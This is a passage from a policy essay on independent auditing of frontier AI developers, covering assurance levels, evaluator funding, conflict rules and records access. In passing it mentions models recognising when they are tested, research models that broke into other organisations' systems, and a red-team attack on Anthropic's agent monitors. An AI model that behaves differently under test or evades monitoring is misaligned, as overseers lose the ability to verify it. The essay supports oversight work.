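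The case for access to raw records is just as strong, since officials discovered the false studies at Industrial Bio-Test only by checking the records behind the reports. For AI, these records include test transcripts, the model's written reasoning and logs of what AI agents did inside the company. Apollo Research (2026) explains that reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it has recognised a test. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified this. Evaluators therefore need a right to search for records the developer has not mentioned.

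How much access auditors need depends on how far they are willing to trust the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the developer's statements | Anything the developer conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
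| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the developer's tests, reading internal documents and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample; skilful fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Monitors the company for years and can examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Also checks the hardware and makes surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

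In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 at best. From level 3 up, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

These levels would make it harder for a developer to present a light check as a thorough one. An auditor may truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can carry out new kinds of cyberattack, but that result is little evidence about the company's other models. Levels 1 and 2 also assume that the developer is not deliberately deceiving the auditor, which would have been false at Industrial Bio-Test.

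Registering tests in advance makes it harder to report only the best results, as the history of antidepressant trials suggests. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to record their question, the system version, their methods and the evidence they would need to reach a conclusion. Evaluators could change the plan later if they explained why, but they would have to report planned and exploratory tests separately.

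The registration system used for drug trials would need two changes to work for AI. If evaluators published their test questions, developers could train models on them, so an oversight body should keep the questions secret and publish only the test plan. A developer may also run thousands of tests in a week, and registering every one would be pointless. The rule could instead cover only the tests a developer intends to use in deciding whether to release a model, and require the developer to report all of them.

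### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues compare developers' freedom to choose their own evaluators with the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

The best evidence for assigning evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment in which some factories were assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

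The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. Two honest teams may get different results from the same AI model, so a fund would have to pay for many repeat evaluations to tell whether an evaluator was lenient or got a favourable result by chance.

Assigning auditors to developers is central to a proposal that Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers, and the government would directly oversee the auditing firms. Industry fees would pay for the audits and help new auditors enter the market. But the fee would be "opt-in", so a developer could stay out if it expected a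 bad report, or threaten to leave after receiving one.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory and divide the work between two bodies. One would decide which evaluators qualify and inspect their work. The other, a fund administrator, would handle the money and the assignments, and neither developers nor evaluators would help to govern it. An evaluation would go through these steps:

1. Qualified evaluators bid for the work by submitting test plans.
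2. A committee rejects plans that are technically weak, insecure or understaffed, and compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators are suitable, it can rotate the work among them.
3. The developer can object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks expertise, but cannot pick a replacement.
4. If the developer refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.
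5. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings.

Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so a developer could not pass by withholding records. Their pay would not depend on what they found, since paying more for each fault would give them a reason to exaggerate. One weakness is that the fund administrator, though governed separately, would be part of the body that inspects the evaluators. Whoever controlled that body might influence both an evaluator's licence and its income.

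Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that having an independent manager run the fund also helps to address the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.

### Five developers and one fund

Suppose five developers must pay into a shared fund. The fund needs $20 million a year and charges each developer 0.02 per cent of its AI revenue. All these figures are invented.

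| Developer | AI revenue | Yearly fee | Cost of evaluating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $12 million | $4 million |
| B | $25 billion | $5 million | $3 million |
| C | $10 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| D | $4 billion | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| E | $1 billion | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $20 million | $12 million |

The other $8 million pays for a reserve for repeat tests and emergencies ($3 million), research on methods and support for new evaluators ($3 million), administration ($1.5 million) and public reports ($0.5 million). Four evaluators are qualified to examine A, and the committee draws one by lot each year.

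If A hired its own evaluator, a harsh report could cost that evaluator a $4 million contract. With the lottery, the evaluator has a one-in-four chance of examining A again next year, whatever it reports. The fund also helps E. Hiring an evaluator directly would take 0.15 per cent of E's revenue, more than twenty times the share that A would spend.

But A supplies 60 per cent of the money. If it challenged the fee in court and withheld payment, the reserve would replace only three months of its contributions. After paying for administration and public reports, the fund would have $6 million a year for evaluations that cost $12 million. No evaluator would have to fear losing a contract with A, but all of them would have a reason not to provoke it. Under the opt-in fee that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose, A could stop paying without going to court.

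Congress could limit each developer's contribution to 30 per cent of the fund. A and B would then pay $6 million each, and the three smaller developers would pay the other $8 million. E's bill would rise from $200,000 to about $530,000, and it would be paying more than five times as large a share of its revenue as A. A bigger reserve would be fairer. By setting aside $3 million a year, the fund could save a full year of A's fees in four years, provided it spent none of the reserve on repeat tests.

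Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms, has a similar problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company to keep adding more.

A could also use objections to influence who examines it. If it persuaded the committee to disqualify three of the four evaluators, it would in effect have chosen the fourth. The committee should therefore publish each developer's objections and its own reasons for accepting them. Because A controls its own computers, it could still give an unwelcome evaluator slow or incomplete access, a problem that only a legal right to the records can deal with.

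### Freedom to disagree

The contrast between Robert Kehoe's confidential reports and Leon Golberg's published ones supports a right to publish, but the sponsors who accept such a rule may be those with less to hide.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes safeguards for evaluators who work inside a developer. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for more. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar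 body. As the system matured, those that nobody had dealt with would go to the government.

Two early assessments show why the terms matter. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

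Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report only to the developer, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator or court. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. That statement might be enough for a customer, but other scientists can't build on a result without knowing how the evaluators got it. The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose would help a science of AI behaviour more.

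The evidence on conflict rules is weaker, because studies of patent examiners and financial regulators have conflicting results. Some rules are still worth adopting without better evidence because they impose little burden. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the company they evaluate. A ban on discussing jobs with a developer during an evaluation would close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in the first evaluators' standard.

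Other rules need adjusting because there are few leading developers. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to independence. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each and would need at least seven to stay below 15. Long cooling-off periods could also exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor with no such ties.

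Whether competition between evaluators helps depends on what they compete for. Credit-rating agencies competed for the banks' business, which encouraged generous ratings. Clair Patterson competed with Kehoe over who was right about lead, and the public benefited. A fund could encourage competition over who is right by giving a second team the same model version and records before that team sees the first team's conclusions. The teams might still disagree, as scientists did over bisphenol A, but they would be working from the same evidence.

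### Where the methods and people come from

The FDA's Division of Pharmacology could tell companies how to test a food additive because its staff ran such tests themselves. A public laboratory for AI would need computers and powerful models as well as scientists. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources to run it were never more than partly independent. A public laboratory could do much of its work on models whose weights anyone can download, but it would need a legal right to use the leading models.

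The institution's most useful job might be to check whether evaluators' tests work. Its scientists could train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to several evaluators, and see which of them detect the misbehaviour. Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions outside the evaluators to do this kind of validation, and want evaluators to acknowledge when no reliable method exists for a question.

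Another proposal is to test the evaluators, as forensic laboratories test their analysts. Ideally, some of an evaluator's ordinary cases would secretly be exercises with known answers, because people, like AI models, may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Evaluators who passed could receive a certificate to take from one employer to another, as toxicologists do. Long-term funding for public laboratories and universities would matter more, because certified evaluators will still go to work for developers if nobody else is hiring. The developers' fees could pay for some of this funding.

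### Cost, leaks and politics

In the invented example, the fund costs the industry one dollar in every five thousand. Delay is a more serious problem, because a level 2 audit takes months and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. Auditors could monitor the company continuously, and a certificate could lapse automatically when a model changes significantly, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

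Developers also have good reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and imposing cooling-off periods, here to protect secrets. Rotating evaluators increases the risk, since one who moved to a new developer every two years would have seen the secrets of all five within ten years. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested software designed to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems.

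Large developers might gain from strict rules that their rivals cannot afford, as George Stigler would have expected. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework supports licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators. Anthropic's support makes these reforms more likely, and basing fees on revenue would remove much of the large developers' advantage.

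Developers could also use a favourable report to defend themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might protect AI companies more than people. Under Connecticut's pilot scheme, for example, verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A lenient evaluation would then harm people who sue the company as well as mislead its customers.

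Bernard Oser's worry that official methods would become fixed too early applies even more to AI, since nobody knows which of today's tests will still work in two years. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding requirements gradually as methods mature. Each required test could also have an expiry date, so that officials would have to justify keeping it. The OECD's guidelines for testing chemicals, by contrast, stay in force unless someone withdraws them.

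No institutional design can remove politics. Both *Frontier AI Auditing* and Kalkar's proposal borrow from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect financial auditors after the Enron scandal. In 2026 the board proposed dropping some of its 2024 standards, including one that made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, also planned to relax some post-Enron audit rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) described how accounting firms were trying to protect the fees they earn under those rules. A profession that profits from compulsory audits can help defend them against politicians, but it will do so even when the audits are useless.

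The American government already intervenes in AI without a neutral evaluator. In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to the model, citing national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same things and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The Federation of American Scientists has criticised a federal plan under which the National Security Agency would help set secret benchmarks and also decide which models met them. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies that had revealed very little about how they tested models. Congress could separate the people who set the standards from those who apply them, and require published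 reasons for each decision. A judge could then overturn a political decision, as one did with the morning-after pill.

A shortage of experts limits how quickly these protections can be introduced. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time for specialised organisations that evaluate the leading models. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If a law required level 3 audits of every developer next year, evaluators would have to rush the work or borrow staff from the companies they were examining. Legislators could start with the two or three most advanced developers and extend the requirement as more evaluators qualified.
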